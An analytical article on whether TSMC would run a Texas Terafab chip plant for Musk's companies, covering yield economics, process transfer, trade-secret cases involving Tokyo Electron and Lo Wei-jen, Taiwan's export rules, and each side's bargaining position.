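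If Wei had agreed to let Musk's employees run a Terafab plant, he would have made a far larger exception than any of these. TSMC has no record of handing an outside operator a process as advanced as the ones planned for Terafab.

His flexibility about ownership is more unusual. TSMC owns a large majority of both ventures it has formed with customers since 2020, though it owned less in some older cases.

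| Fab or company that TSMC ran | Start of the arrangement | TSMC's share | Other owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaferTech, Washington State | 1996 | 57% | Altera, Analog Devices, ISSI and others |
| Acer's chip company, Taiwan | 1999 | 30% | Acer and others |
| JASM, Kumamoto | 2021 | 86.5% under the 2024 plan | Sony, Denso, Toyota |
| ESMC, Dresden | 2023 | 70% | Bosch, Infineon, NXP |

WaferTech resembles the usual idea of a joint venture at Terafab, since its American customers invested and TSMC ran the fab. The Acer case is closer to what Wei seemed to leave open in Texas, because TSMC ran a fab in which other companies held most of the shares. TSMC bought 30 percent of a struggling memory chip maker from the computer company Acer, took over management and began converting the fab to foundry work.

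The arrangement with Acer lasted only about a year, because TSMC absorbed the company in 2000. Around the same time, TSMC bought out its partners in WaferTech. Musk's companies might therefore want a contract that specifies who runs the plant and also limits TSMC's right to buy more of it.

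## Why does output depend on who runs a fab?

Two teams can run the same recipe on the same kind of machines and get very different numbers of working chips. Wei gave no reason for his condition, but this difference would be a reason for it even if TSMC trusted Musk's companies with all its secrets.

### Small errors over a thousand steps

A serious mistake at any one step can ruin a chip. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. A chip's chance of getting through all of them is 0.9999 raised to the 1,000th power, or about 90 percent. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, that chance falls to about 37 percent.

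Engineers usually track the same problem through defect density, the average number of chip-killing flaws per square centimeter of wafer. The simplest formula for yield, the share of chips that work, is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where Y is the yield, A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the defect density. A·D is the average number of killer flaws per chip. If flaws land at random and independently of each other, the exponential gives the chance that a chip has none.

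The table applies the formula to a small chip and a large one. The large chip has an area of 6 square centimeters, and about 90 fit on a wafer. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real fab.

| Defect density (flaws per cm²) | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of a 6 cm² chip | Working 6 cm² chips per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% | about 49 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 30% | about 27 |
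| 0.3 | 74% | 17% | about 15 |

Processing the wafer costs about the same in each row, so a working large chip costs more than three times as much at 0.3 flaws per square centimeter as at 0.1. The cost of a small chip rises much less, so the operator's skill matters most for big AI processors. Real yields of large chips are usually better than the formula predicts, because flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any, and because designers include spare circuits so that a chip with one flaw may still be usable.

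Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, used fab data to estimate the cost of poor yields. They compared eight processes for making the same type of memory chip and assumed that every wafer cost $1,000, so that only yield made a difference. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15 on average. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the best producer in the sample. The gaps later narrowed, but some remained after three years.

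### How an operator lowers the defect density

The flaws are hard to trace because each step causes few of them. At a defect density of 0.1, the wafer in the example has about 54 killer flaws. If 1,000 steps contributed equally, each would add about one flaw per 19 wafers. A machine that spoiled one chip on every second wafer would cause about nine times as many flaws as the average step, but an engineer who checked only a wafer or two might easily miss it.

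Operators therefore measure constantly. Inspection machines scan wafers between steps and compare neighboring chips, which should look identical. The pattern of flaws on a wafer may hint at the cause. A curved scratch, for example, suggests a polishing machine. Engineers can also compare wafers that went through different machines of the same type. Once they suspect a cause, they can change a setting for half a batch of wafers and compare the two halves. They change only one setting at a time so that they know which change helped.

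Appleyard and colleagues distinguish problems caused by stray particles from those caused by manufacturing steps that miss their physical tolerances, for example by leaving a film too thick. Missed tolerances are a more serious problem in new processes, because engineers don't yet understand how the settings affect each other.

A wafer spends months in the fab, so a team that waited for the final tests could run only a few rounds of experiments a year. Engineers shorten the wait by running part of the process on test wafers, and they start long before the main fab opens. In LSEG's transcript of TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that A14, the generation after N2, was already yielding close to 90 percent on a memory test circuit. TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028. The test circuit is tiny, so a large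 processor would have a much lower yield at the same defect density, but TSMC will have run years of experiments before the ramp starts. Wei said that developing such a process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years in total.

A company with several fabs can also use what it learns at one to prevent problems at the others. If engineers at one fab trace a flaw to a worn part, the other fabs can replace the same part before they lose any chips. This works best when the fabs have the same machines with the same settings. An outsider running a single fab would have to find more problems itself, unless the company that supplied the process kept sending it fixes.

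### Learning by doing

Economists call this kind of improvement learning by doing. The main measurement for chips comes from Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), which used 32 companies' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM chips between 1974 and 1992. Irwin and Klenow had no data on production costs, so they inferred the costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition.

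On average, costs fell by about 20 percent each time a company's experience doubled. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country.

Suppose one company has made 100 million chips of some generation and a newcomer has made 1 million. A rough calculation with these estimates puts the newcomer's costs at more than four times the leader's if it learns only from its own chips. If it also learns 0.3 times as much from each of the leader's chips as from one of its own, its experience is equivalent to making about 31 million chips, and its costs are only about 45 percent higher than the leader's. That is still a large disadvantage, but a company that badly needed chips might accept it.

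Musk's companies probably couldn't count on learning that much from others. The estimate comes from the memory chip industry, where many companies made nearly identical products. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the leading edge of logic, and each has its own process. The companies in the sample also already knew how to make chips.

Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one generation to the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. This makes a new generation the best time for a newcomer to enter, because the leader's old experience helps less. But recent experience may still matter. Cabral and Leiblein's *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (2001) found that companies with production experience in the generation just before were more likely to adopt a new process, while experience with older generations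 made no detectable difference. Adopting a process is different from running it well, but Musk's companies have no experience with any generation.

### What gets lost when a process moves

If TSMC licensed its process, Musk's employees would need to learn what TSMC's engineers already know. Irwin and Klenow couldn't test how well such knowledge moves between plants because their data covered whole companies. They quote a study of the Japanese industry that found plants could pass on only part of what they learned, but also IBM engineers who wrote that their plants in Germany and Vermont shared improvements quickly.

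Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that companies effectively lost some knowledge when they moved a new process from development to mass production, because that knowledge was specific to the place where engineers had developed the process. New processes did better when the company had a dedicated development fab, when that fab was close to the manufacturing fab, and when both had the same equipment.

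They also found that yields improved because engineers worked on them deliberately, and that making more chips wasn't enough. This is partly good news for Musk, who could hire many engineers and give them time to experiment. But Appleyard and colleagues, who describe the same research, say that hiring a rival's best process engineers isn't enough to reproduce its process, because much of the skill belongs to the organization. Written instructions also often omit failed experiments, which may be recorded only in one engineer's notebook or memory.

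Transferring a process well from one fab to another takes a lot of work. Appleyard and colleagues studied a company, under the pseudonym "Multiplex Electronics," that wanted the receiving fab's yield to be within 1 percent of the development fab's. To check the transfer, the two fabs each partly processed more than 200 test wafers. After that, a committee had to approve every change to the process, and all the fabs running the process had to adopt each approved change.

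Intel used to let each new fab adapt processes to its own equipment and working practices, and with one generation of process, new fabs took about a year to match the original line's yields. In the 1990s, Intel introduced a rule called Copy Exactly, which required new fabs to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. With the next generation, two new fabs matched the original line's yields from the start. So a process can move without losing yield, at least between fabs that belong to one company and have access to the original engineers.

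These findings are about 30 years old, and processes have since become far more complicated, which probably makes transfer harder. Appleyard and colleagues found that fabs starting with high defect densities had the most trouble catching up when they used the most advanced processes of the time. But the management practices that helped most fabs mattered much less at fabs making custom chips, and most of those fabs were foundries. These foundries changed their processes often and in small steps, so the findings may apply less well to TSMC than to Intel or a memory maker.

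### TSMC's experience in Arizona

Arizona is the best recent test of whether TSMC can reproduce its yields in the United States. TSMC announced its first fab there in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then its chairman, postponed production to 2025, saying there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

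TSMC also relied on Taiwanese staff to run the fab. It trained American engineers in Taiwan, and The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. Volume production began in late 2024, close to the original schedule.

TSMC's Arizona yields were good almost immediately. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that the head of TSMC's American business had put them about four percentage points above those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. In January 2025 Wei more cautiously called them comparable. Both spoke for the company, but TSMC's customers would soon have noticed if the claims were badly wrong.

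The delay, then, came mostly from building and equipping the fab, and TSMC's skill at running fabs did little to prevent it. That skill seems to have mattered once the machines were in place. This suggests that TSMC might not build a Terafab plant in Texas any faster than Musk would, but would probably get more working chips out of it in the first years.

Two things limit the comparison. The Arizona fab started with a 4-nanometer process that TSMC had already run in Taiwan for about two years, and TSMC had solved many of its problems there. Also, no outside company has run the same process in a similar fab, so nobody knows how much worse one would have done.

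TSMC prefers to start its newest processes near its researchers. In April 2026 Wei said that the company ramps them up in Taiwan because of "the need for tight integration with R&D operations" (quoted in Nenni 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). This fits what Hatch and Mowery found about distance. Even TSMC might therefore struggle to match its Taiwanese yields if a Texas plant had to start with a brand-new process. Terafab's plans call for technology beyond the 2-nanometer class, which TSMC would normally introduce in Taiwan.

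Arizona's second fab will use a 3-nanometer process, which is also well established in Taiwan. TSMC was installing its machines in October 2026 and had moved up the start of volume production to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reported. Despite good yields, production abroad still costs more than in Taiwan. TSMC said on the July call that it expects its growing overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later.

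### Musk's plan for the tools

According to 박, Musk said in October that he planned to modify standard machines and build custom ones at the bottlenecks. He said he had visited the fabs of TSMC, Samsung and others and that they didn't use custom equipment, whereas Tesla was very good at making its own production machinery.

Musk also admitted that he had no idea yet how to make microchips, which he called one of the hardest things in the world to do, according to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克：Terrafab工厂将“造出比任何人都更好的芯片*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. He thought his companies would probably find a better way than anyone else's, though it might take years. That is hard to reconcile with the target of volume production in 2028, which he called "very aggressive," according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

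There is a reasonable case for the plan. A fab can't make wafers faster than its slowest group of machines allows, so speeding up that group by 20 percent could raise the fab's output by up to 20 percent without a new building. Established chipmakers may also be too conservative. Multiplex Electronics preferred off-the-shelf machines and resisted modifications that would make its fabs differ, which sometimes delayed its adoption of better equipment. Appleyard and colleagues worried that such strict rules could discourage engineers in the manufacturing fabs from solving problems.

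Terafab would also have some advantages as a new, captive plant. It would make a few chip designs in large numbers, while TSMC serves hundreds of customers. It would also have no older products to disrupt. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process often hurts existing ones in the same fab because it takes engineers away from them.

If Terafab reaches its planned size, it will have plenty of output to learn from. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that 700,000 of the million monthly wafers would be for memory, which would leave as many as 300,000 for logic. But that volume would come too late to help with the first chips in 2028.

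Process engineers would object that a faster machine isn't worth much if it also causes more defects. Suppose a modified machine raises wafer output by 20 percent in the example above. If it also raises the defect density from 0.10 to 0.13, the fab makes almost exactly as many working large chips as before, but has paid to process 20 percent more wafers. If the density rises to 0.15, the fab makes about 11 percent fewer working large chips than before.

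Modified machines would also be a problem if the fab used TSMC's process, because TSMC's settings are for its own machines. The more Terafab's machines differed, the less those settings would help, and the harder it would be to use fixes from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or Arizona. TSMC would therefore want to control both the staff and the machines, even if Musk's companies had paid for the machines.

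Supporters can point to Musk's record with rockets and electric cars, where established companies also underestimated him. SpaceX improved its rockets by flying them, watching what failed and trying again. Engineers know at once when a rocket fails and have measurements from the flight, but a bad change in a fab may show up only months later, after thousands more wafers have gone through the same machine. Tesla's experience with custom machinery is also mixed. In 2018, when the company was struggling to make enough Model 3 cars, Musk said that it had automated too much and called this his mistake.

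The safest way to follow Musk's plan would be to try the new machines first at Tesla's research fab near Austin. Tesla had ordered equipment for that fab by July (Chen, 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab*). The test would still miss problems that appear only at higher volume, since a volume fab may run up to ten times as many wafers as a development fab.

### Musk's plan for cleanrooms

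Musk has also argued that chipmakers are wrong about cleanrooms, where workers wear full-body suits to keep particles off the wafers. The Chinese commentary *想让黄仁勋当CEO？* (差评, 2026) reports that he talked early in the year about eating a cheeseburger and smoking a cigar in his own fab. He was partly joking, and it isn't clear how much he plans to relax cleanroom rules.

The idea has some basis, because wafers in a modern fab are rarely exposed to the air in the room. They travel between machines in sealed pods, and the machines have their own filtered air. If the pods and machines keep the wafers clean enough, a fab might save money by filtering the rest of the hall less thoroughly.

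差评 reports that chip engineers ridiculed the remark, objecting mainly that smoke particles could ruin the equipment. When workers open the machines for necessary maintenance, whatever is in the room can get inside. Smoke and food also give off vapors that can pass through ordinary particle filters and damage light-sensitive coatings or lenses. A somewhat less clean hall might work if Musk's engineers tested it carefully, but smoking in one would be a bad idea.

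Even a careful test would carry more risk than the savings might justify. If relaxing the rules raised the defect density from 0.10 to 0.12, the fab would lose about 11 percent of its working large chips. The savings on air filters and suits would have to exceed the value of those lost chips.

### Does the operator have to be TSMC?

The evidence gives TSMC good reason to want an experienced operator. A fab run by beginners would probably make far fewer working chips in its first years, especially if the chips were large. That could also hurt TSMC, since customers might blame its process for the operator's mistakes.

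The evidence doesn't show that only TSMC could run a Terafab plant. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs, and an experienced company can learn another's process. GlobalFoundries learned the 14-nanometer process it licensed from Samsung and later used it to make processors for AMD. But GlobalFoundries had already run advanced fabs for years, so its success is weak evidence of how Musk's companies would do.

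The start-up Rapidus is a closer comparison, because it is also new to chipmaking. It sent engineers to work with IBM in New York, and in 2025 it announced working prototype transistors. But it doesn't plan to start volume production until 2027, and a few good prototypes are much easier to make than thousands of good wafers a month.

TSMC would have a large advantage in running its own process because no other company has run the most advanced generations of it. That advantage would be greatest while production was ramping up. If Musk's employees worked alongside TSMC's for several years, as Sony's were expected to do in Kumamoto, they might be able to take over the plant without a large loss of yield. Wei didn't say whether TSMC would ever agree to that. If it wouldn't, yield can't be its only reason for wanting to run the plant.

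## What could TSMC lose if someone else ran its process?

TSMC could lose trade secrets, future orders from Musk's companies and the confidence of its other customers. Intel's presence at Terafab would make these losses more likely. Taiwan's government might also object to letting outsiders run the process.

These explanations come from outside TSMC. 박, writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that people in the chip industry worry that know-how could pass to Musk's companies and that the customer could become a competitor. 박 interprets Wei's condition in light of these worries, but notes that Wei did not mention leaks of technology or know-how on the call. The arguments below therefore show what TSMC would have good reason to fear, but they don't establish why Wei set the condition.

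### What Musk's engineers could learn

Chipmakers keep much of a process secret because patenting it would mean publishing it, and the protection usually ends after 20 years. A competitor can buy a finished chip, cut it open and measure its layers under an electron microscope, but this won't reveal the temperatures, gas flows and timings that produced them. The engineers running the process see these settings every day, and they also know which flaws keep coming back and which fixes didn't work.

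If Musk's employees ran a TSMC process, TSMC would have to give them this information or accept a lower yield. A licence could forbid them to use it for anything else. But if one of them later chose an unusually good setting for another process, TSMC would struggle to prove that the engineer had remembered it rather than found it by experiment.

TSMC has described this kind of harm in an unrelated case about a process for power chips. According to 智慧財產及商業法院's *刑事裁定 115年度刑營秘聲字第7號* (2026), an order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, TSMC argued that a competitor with its secrets could copy TSMC's success, greatly shorten its own learning curve and enter the market sooner. TSMC was asking for a secrecy order, so it had reason to stress the danger. Still, this was a 0.13-micron process, a generation that dates back to about 2001, and TSMC would presumably worry far more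 about a process it had only just introduced.

### The theft of 2-nanometer secrets

The best-documented recent leak went to one of TSMC's suppliers, Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-making machines. Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Prosecutors said that between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential information that could help his new employer win more equipment orders for TSMC's advanced processes.

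Chen met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and had them log in to TSMC's database remotely so he could get photographs of the screen, 张 reported. He obtained more than ten documents this way.

In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other engineers to between two and six years. These were the first convictions under a 2022 law protecting Taiwan's most important technologies (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two engineers' appeals on July 30 (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). An employee of the subsidiary given a suspended sentence for destroying evidence was still appealing.

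The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, or about $5 million, but suspended the fine on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. The subsidiary told Reuters it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Investigators found TSMC's secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said it had no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached anyone else.

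Chen wanted to know how TSMC used its machines so that his company could sell TSMC more of them. Musk's engineers at Terafab would value much the same information for the machines they plan to modify, and they could get it legally under a licence.

The case also shows that Wei's condition does not guarantee secrecy. The secrets got out even though TSMC ran the plants concerned and employed the people who logged in.

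TSMC did not break with Tokyo Electron afterwards. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2026, Wei said the two companies still had a good supply relationship, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). This suggests that TSMC can tolerate some risk of leaks when it needs a partner. But Tokyo Electron's machines are hard to replace, and its technicians work in fabs where TSMC controls where they can go.

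### The suit against Lo Wei-jen

TSMC is in a dispute with Lo Wei-jen, a much more senior former employee, but the central claim is unproven. Lo was a senior vice president who helped bring TSMC's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer processes into mass production. He retired in July 2025 and joined Intel that October.

In November TSMC sued Lo for breaking a non-compete agreement. It alleged that he had accessed sensitive information on its 2-nanometer and A14 processes before retiring, according to TechNode (2025), and that he might have breached Taiwan's trade-secrets law. Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that TSMC said he had very likely passed secrets to Intel. Intel denied the accusations. Prosecutors searched Lo's homes in Taipei and Hsinchu and seized computers, according to ChannelNews' *Ex-TSMC Executive’s Homes Raided Amid Trade Secrets Dispute with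 Intel*.

In February 2026 the court allowed TSMC to have up to NT$750 million (about $23 million) of Lo's property frozen if TSMC first put up NT$250 million as security. These amounts appear in 智慧財產及商業法院's *民事裁定 115年度民聲字第12號* (2026), a later order about which bank could provide the security. By July the authorities had begun seizing his shares and real estate, according to Zafar's *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (2026). A freeze only keeps property available in case TSMC wins, so it is weak evidence that Lo took anything.

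An older case shows why TSMC might not want to rely on lawsuits. Liang Mong-song, a leading TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later worked for Samsung. Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled for TSMC in 2015, but by then Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometer chips, ahead of TSMC's competing process.

TSMC was also the operator in Lo's and Liang's cases. Running a Texas plant wouldn't stop TSMC's employees from leaving for better-paid jobs, and Musk's companies could try to hire them. But it would limit the number of people outside TSMC who know the process.

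### How much would running the plant protect?

As operator, TSMC could decide who entered the fab and what each person saw on screen, and could watch for unusual behavior. In the power-chip case, TSMC gave the court a screenshot from a recording of the defendant's remote session, and could specify that he had viewed page 24 of a file at 7:46 one evening. If Musk's companies ran the computers, TSMC would have to ask them for such records.

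Running the plant itself would also help TSMC keep legal protection for its trade secrets. In Taiwan and the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. TSMC pointed to its confidentiality agreements and its controls on remote access when it asked for the secrecy order. A licence could require Musk's companies to take similar measures, but TSMC would then depend on them to enforce the rules against their own staff.

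Some information would still pass between the two sides if TSMC ran a plant on Musk's site.

| What they might share | What Musk's companies could learn | What could limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, water and gas supplies | How busy the fab is and which gases it uses | Separate supplies, or meters that show only totals |
| Tools that Musk's companies own | Settings and fault data stored in the machines | A contract that gives TSMC sole access to the data |
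| Engineers on loan from Musk's companies | Whatever TSMC lets them see | Restricted areas and logins |
| Test results for Musk's own chips | The yield, and from it the defect density | Not much, since a customer needs these results |
| Visits by Musk or his managers | The fab's layout and choice of tools | Escorts and agreed routes |

Most of these are manageable. TSMC's customers already see test results for their own chips, and the Kumamoto plans offer a precedent for engineers on loan. The tools would be the hardest to settle because Musk wants to improve them, and an engineer can hardly improve a machine without seeing how it behaves in production. Owners of expensive machines also usually expect to inspect them.

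### Would Musk's companies become a competitor?

A customer that learned to run TSMC's process might need TSMC less for the next process. Musk has been open about his ambitions as a chipmaker.

TSMC has twice accused Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese foundry founded in 2000, of using its trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million, plus shares, in 2009. SMIC is now China's largest foundry.

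The comparison is imperfect because SMIC sells to other chip designers, while Terafab's plans include no outside buyers. At first, TSMC would mainly risk losing orders from Musk. But owners of captive fabs are often tempted to sell spare capacity. If Terafab reached the 300,000 logic wafers a month implied by its long-term plans and Musk's companies used 90 percent of them, the remaining 30,000 would equal three-quarters of the planned monthly output of TSMC's Dresden fab. A licence could forbid sales to outsiders, at least of chips made with TSMC's process.

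GlobalFoundries' history is a good reason to doubt that one licence would create a lasting rival. It ran Samsung's 14-nanometer process successfully, but in 2018 it gave up developing its own 7-nanometer process, and AMD moved its most advanced processors to TSMC. Developing a new process takes different skills from running an existing one, and it requires a research organization that costs billions of dollars a year. Musk's companies could perhaps afford that, but they would still have to return to TSMC for each new generation until their own research produced results.

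TSMC might face this competitor even if it keeps its process secret. Before the talks, Musk planned to use Intel's process, and if his companies learn to run it well, TSMC will still lose the orders.

If TSMC ran the plant, Musk's companies would learn more slowly, because watching experienced operators teaches less than doing the work. Their goals wouldn't change, though, and they could develop their own process at the research fab near Austin while TSMC's plant supplied their chips. The better TSMC ran the plant, the more time they would have to do so.

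### Would other customers send their designs to Terafab?

TSMC's customers trust it partly because it sells no chips of its own. To make a chip, the foundry needs the complete layout, which it turns into photomasks. It also learns how many chips the customer wants and when, which can reveal a product launch.

Many of TSMC's customers compete with Musk. Nvidia sells computers for self-driving cars. Google designs its own AI chips and trains models that compete with xAI's, and Amazon is building a satellite network to rival SpaceX's Starlink. None of them would want Musk's employees handling their photomasks.

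This matters only if TSMC wants to make competitors' chips at Terafab. Their designs would never go there if the plant served only Musk's companies. But Wei didn't say whose chips TSMC would make there.

Apple is the usual example of a customer leaving a foundry that was also a competitor. Samsung made the processors for the first iPhones while selling its own phones. Apple moved this work to TSMC between 2014 and 2016, while it was suing Samsung for copying its phones. Distrust may have contributed, but TSMC also had attractive technology, and Apple kept buying memory and screens from Samsung.

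Other companies have been less cautious. Qualcomm has used Samsung to make its top phone processors even though Samsung designs competing ones, and Nvidia used Samsung for most of its 2020 generation of graphics cards. Customers will apparently accept a competitor as their manufacturer if the price and capacity are right and they believe the competitor's chip designers are kept away from their files. But Samsung had years to build those safeguards, and Musk's companies would be starting from nothing.

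Wei's condition deals better with the risk to customers' chip designs than with the other risks to TSMC. In Dresden, Infineon and NXP compete with each other in car chips, yet both agreed to invest in a fab that TSMC runs. Customers at Terafab could likewise deal only with TSMC, which could make the photomasks elsewhere and keep Musk's staff out of the building. Musk's companies might still work out from the electricity bill how busy the fab was, but they couldn't reconstruct a chip from that.

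If Musk's companies owned the plant and TSMC ran it, customers that compete with them might also worry that Musk's orders would be filled first in a shortage. Physical security wouldn't remove that worry. TSMC would have to put the rules for dividing capacity into its contracts, and customers would have to believe that the plant's owners couldn't pressure TSMC to make exceptions.

### Intel on the same campus

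Intel announced in April 2026 that it was joining Terafab. 박 reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that the cooperation would continue. TSMC could therefore end up on the same campus as one of its two competitors in leading-edge chips.

Secrets would most likely pass between TSMC and Intel through Musk's own engineers. If they ran one line with Intel's 14A process and another with TSMC's, they would naturally try a fix from one line on the other. They might not think of it as passing on a secret. If they then asked Intel for help with a problem, they could reveal what TSMC did differently.

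The suit against Lo makes this more sensitive. TSMC has accused Lo, Intel's new executive, of taking its most advanced secrets, so letting a third company run both firms' processes side by side would be awkward. Tan wrote to Intel's staff that he fully supported Lo (Bruyas, 2025, *Chipmaker battle*).

However, information already moves between Intel and TSMC by other routes. Lo worked at Intel for 18 years before he joined TSMC. The two companies buy from the same toolmakers, and Intel is a TSMC customer. Sharing a campus would add to the existing risk.

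If TSMC ran its own building with its own staff, Musk's engineers wouldn't know its settings and so couldn't carry them to Intel's line, which would solve the most serious problem. But TSMC's employees would still live in the same small Texas towns as Intel's and might change jobs without moving house. Intel might also leave, or take a smaller role, if TSMC became the main operator. *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) treats Intel's future as one of the main questions raised by the reports that Musk was softening his position.

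### Taiwan's rules on technology abroad

Taiwan's government wants TSMC to use its newest processes in Taiwan before taking them abroad. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to require companies to get approval for certain large or sensitive foreign investments. The government can refuse if an investment would harm national security or economic development. The maximum fine is about NT$10 million (roughly $300,000), which is trivial for TSMC, but the company is very unlikely to defy the government openly. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC and has a seat on its board.

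In 2025, Premier Cho Jung-tai described an "N-1" rule, under which TSMC's plants abroad must be at least one generation behind its plants in Taiwan. Later that year, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council described a stricter "N-2" rule, with a gap of two generations.

The difference would matter a lot for Terafab because Musk wants volume production there in 2028, when TSMC plans to start making A14 chips. Much also depends on whether officials count A16, an improved version of N2, as a separate generation.

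| Newest process allowed in Texas once A14 is in production | If A16 counts | If A16 doesn't count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-1 | A16 | N2 |
| N-2 | N2 | 3-nanometer generation |

Terafab's plans call for technology beyond the 2-nanometer class, so only an N-1 rule that counted A16 would clearly allow it that year.

None of this depends on who runs the plant. If the rule kept A14 out of Texas, it would do so whether TSMC or Musk ran the plant there. The investment review might apply more clearly to a plant that TSMC paid for than to a licence, because a company that only licenses its process isn't investing abroad. The law therefore doesn't explain well why Wei was flexible about ownership but firm about operation.

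It may still have influenced him indirectly. Taiwan's list of protected technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below, which would cover any process suitable for Terafab. The 2022 law punishes people who take such secrets without permission, but wouldn't stop TSMC from sharing its own. Still, officials would probably be more alarmed by a deal that taught a foreign company to run the process than by another TSMC-run fab in the United States. They could also attach security conditions to an approval, which TSMC could promise to meet only if it controlled the plant.

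Enforcement would be harder in Texas under either arrangement. In the Tokyo Electron case, the suspects were in Taiwan, and Tokyo Electron had a subsidiary there that could be fined. Taiwanese prosecutors couldn't easily reach an American engineer in Grimes County, so TSMC would need help from the American courts. It could turn to US trade-secrets laws, but it would be suing or accusing the employees of a customer, and possibly of its landlord.

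## Which side can do without the other?

TSMC could walk away from the talks more easily than Musk could. It expects for several years to sell everything its fabs can make, and it has room to expand elsewhere in the United States. Musk has other ways to get chips, and Intel's process is still open to him. But none of his alternatives looks likely to give him a large working fab by his target of late 2028.

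### TSMC's business without Terafab

TSMC already has more orders than it can fill. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, according to the transcript that 张 published. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 66.4 percent, and its operating margin, which also subtracts research and administration, was 58.7 percent. That comes to an operating profit of about $27 billion in three months, well above the $16.8 billion budget for Terafab's first phase. TSMC expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion.

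TSMC doesn't need Musk's money to build fabs either. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, which means it spends as much as Terafab's first-phase budget in a little over three months. Analysts expect it to spend even more in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion and a UBS forecast of $90 billion. At the end of September it had $126 billion in cash and securities, more than the $119 billion planned for all four phases of Terafab up to 2036. TSMC has other uses for that money, but a customer's offer to pay for a fab gives it little incentive.

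In July Wei said he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he couldn't rule out a dip before then (LSEG). If he is right, TSMC can fill any fab it opens in the next few years without Musk's orders. In October Wei said TSMC had almost 20 plants under construction and gave production dates for four 3-nanometer fabs. TSMC had already finished the one in Arizona and had only just decided to add the second one in Tainan.

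| 3-nanometer fab | Planned start of volume production |
| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, another new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Second Kumamoto fab, Japan | 2028 |

TSMC also has space in Arizona. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company had bought a second piece of land there to build more fabs. In July he added $100 billion to the Arizona plan, probably enough for four or more extra plants, some for 2-nanometer and newer processes. TSMC could also build its own plant in Texas, though it hadn't decided to by mid-October, according to Newtalk.

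### Why TSMC might still want a deal

Room for new fabs is scarce in Taiwan. TSMC told investors in April that it was winding down two old fabs and would use the space for leading-edge work. Energy is also a worry because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. During the trouble in the Middle East that spring, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the government had secured enough natural gas "through at least May," about six weeks ahead. Terafab has a large site with water and plans for its own power plant. If SpaceX builds it on time, a fab there might not have to wait for the public grid.

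Equipment may matter more than land. Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks, but in October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, though he said TSMC had prepared early with its suppliers. If Musk's companies have secured early deliveries, those machines could be the most useful thing they bring to a deal, since TSMC has plenty of money but may have to wait for equipment.

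Musk could also become a very large customer. At $20,000 a wafer, a modest price for leading-edge chips, the 300,000 logic wafers a month that Terafab might eventually make would be worth $72 billion a year, or about 40 percent of the $176 billion in revenue TSMC is on course to make in 2026. TSMC probably gives that plan little weight. Wei said in July that every customer tells him the truth about its future demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth," meaning that the forecasts add up to more chips than the customers will need. TSMC therefore makes its own estimates and checks the progress of its customers' data centers.

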